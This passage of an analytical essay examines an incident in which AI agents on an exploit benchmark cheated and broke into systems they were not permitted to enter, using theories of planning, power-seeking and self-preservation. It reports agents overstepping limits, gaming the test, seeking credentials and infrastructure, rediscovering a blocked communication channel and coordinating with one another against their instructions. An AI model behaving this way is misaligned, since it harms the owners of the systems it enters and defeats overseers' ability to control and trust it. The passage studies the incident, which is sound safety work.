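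If the agents are planners pursuing a task past its limits, they should overstep most often when the permitted route is blocked, look for another route when somebody closes the first, and do both more often as they become more persistent. The Hugging Face agents fit the first prediction well, as they usually started looking for ways to cheat after finding that their task was impossible. The second prediction has some support. OpenAI had already noticed agents misusing the shared service, and on 6 July it replaced the service with a fresh copy, erasing their messages. By 8 July, new agents were using the service to communicate again, though this shows only that they rediscovered a route that was still open.

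The evidence for the third prediction is mixed. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra support it, as do AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's own comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't. Some of the agents' restraint is also hard to explain if they were only trying to maximize their score. The agent that vetoed the email gave up a possible source of information because it judged that sending the message would be wrong.

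The incident only partly supports the theory that planners seek power. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample wanted login details or infrastructure, which are useful for almost any goal. But many agents also risked ending their own runs to get information for others. One, which thought it would be disqualified because of how it had already seen the flag, reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is compatible with self-preservation being an instrumental goal, since an agent that thinks it can no longer succeed has little reason to keep itself running, but it contradicts the idea that these agents valued their own survival for its own sake. Their willingness to help one another fits neither account especially well, and they may have learned it in training.

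### What planning, knowledge, training and permissions contributed

The agents clearly planned. One coordinated hundreds of others, assigned lines of research and recruited agents for risky experiments from among those that were running out of time. They could hardly have kept such a project going without some ability to plan over several days. The number of agents also mattered, because each one was another chance to find a way out, just as each extra plan in a search is another chance to get past a guardrail. Once one agent had found a way to communicate, others could use it too, so the group could achieve more than its best member could have alone.

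The agents knew a great deal about software, which helped them, and they knew that they were taking a test. But they were wrong about the scorer, and some thought Hugging Face might be running the programs they were supposed to break. A more accurate world model would probably have prevented this attack, because the agents would have known that they could submit the flags. LeCun could fairly cite this as a case where better prediction would have reduced harm. But the agents would still have cheated, and better prediction would have made an agent with the same aim more dangerous if it had a real check to defeat.

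Training is the most likely source of the agents' persistence and may also explain their cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain situations. They may therefore have treated messages from unknown senders as legitimate instructions. OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the research model, and METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

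Stix and colleagues separate affordances from permissions, which are what people authorise a system to do. The Hugging Face agents had far more affordances than permissions, since they could reach systems they weren't allowed to enter. Restricting access would probably have stopped the attack whatever caused it, and METR thinks the cybersecurity filters would have blocked many of the steps. But neither measure would show whether the agents would still try to cheat if they could.

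The other three causes are much harder to separate. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may differ in planning ability, knowledge and training all at once, so comparing their results can't show which difference mattered. METR couldn't experiment on the research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running the models again in similar situations, searching the training data for earlier incidents, and ideally removing parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes.

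None of these systems was an explicit planner of the kind LeCun wants to build, so the incidents don't test his claim that his design would be controllable. An explicit planner whose only objective was to pass ExploitGym would have the same reason to cheat. Its engineers could add a penalty for entering other people's systems and check how much weight it had. The language-model agents also had a limit written into their instructions, and many recognised that they were breaking it, but nobody could inspect the agents beforehand to see how little the limit would affect their behaviour.
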